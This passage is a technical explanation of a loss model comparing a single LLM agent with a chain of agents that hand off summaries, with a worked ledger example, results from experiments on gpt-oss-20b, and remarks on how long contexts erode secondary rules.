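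- The task succeeds only if every step does, and steps fail independently once the length of the context is taken into account.
- A step's loss rises in a straight line with the number of tokens c in the context: g(c) = g₀ + λc.
- The context starts with c₀ tokens of instructions and grows by k tokens per step. A single agent keeps all of it.
- Each new agent in a chain starts with the instructions and a summary of s tokens. Every handoff adds the same loss, h, for information missing from the summary.
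- Both systems have the same number of reasoning tokens per step, and writing summaries costs nothing.

The total losses for the single agent (SA) and the chain, or decomposed system (D), are then:

G_SA = L(g₀ + λc₀) + λk × L(L + 1) / 2

G_D = L(g₀ + λc₀ + λk) + (L − 1)(λs + h)

The single agent's loss contains L², because it takes more steps and also has a longer context at each one. The chain's loss grows in proportion to L. The chain does better when:

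L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

In Anchan and Sen's example, c₀ = 1,000, k = 400, s = 300, g₀ = 0.002, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. So λk is 0.002, λs is 0.0015, and the break-even point is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5. One agent is better for up to 21 transactions, and the chain is better from 22 onward. The formulas give these probabilities of success:

| Transactions | One agent | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% |
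| 21 | 54.4% | 53.8% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% |

Handing over after every transaction is usually too frequent. With these values, the best number of transactions per agent in a long task is √(2h / λk), or about 4.5. If each agent handles five transactions, the probability of completing 50 transactions successfully rises from 22% to 41%.

Anchan and Sen tested their model with gpt-oss-20b on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They first measured how much the failure rate rose with context length and how much each handoff reduced performance. From this, they predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would begin to outperform a single agent at about 10 transactions. The single agent got the final balance right in 49%, 4% and 0% of the ledgers, and the chain in 64%, 18% and 10%. The model correctly predicted that the chain would do better at all three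 lengths, but the experiment did not test its prediction that a single agent would do better on ledgers below the break-even point.

The same reasoning applies to unrelated jobs. Two 20-step jobs lose about twice as much to the growing context when they share a context as when each has its own. A single agent that clears its context between jobs gets the same benefit, so in this model the benefit comes from the fresh context rather than the second agent. The model counts only tokens, so it does not predict same-domain interference. It also leaves out constraint bleed, which is another reason to keep jobs apart.

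A second duty may have a different break-even point from the primary task. In another experiment, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between a formatting rule and an arithmetic problem. With the longest text, gpt-oss-20b gave a wrong number 6% of the time, about as often as with no added text, but it left out the required answer line 25.5% of the time, up from zero. A fresh context could have helped the model follow the rule, though it would hardly have helped with the arithmetic. Anchan and Sen expect repeating the rule next to the problem to help too, although a closing reminder made little difference in Mittal's much shorter prompts.

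Handoffs can also do more harm to the second duty, because a summary that describes the bug may still leave out a half-noticed flaw. If each handoff had a 10% chance of losing a detail that the security report needed, h would be −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. With the other values from the ledger example, the break-even point would rise from 22 steps to 107.
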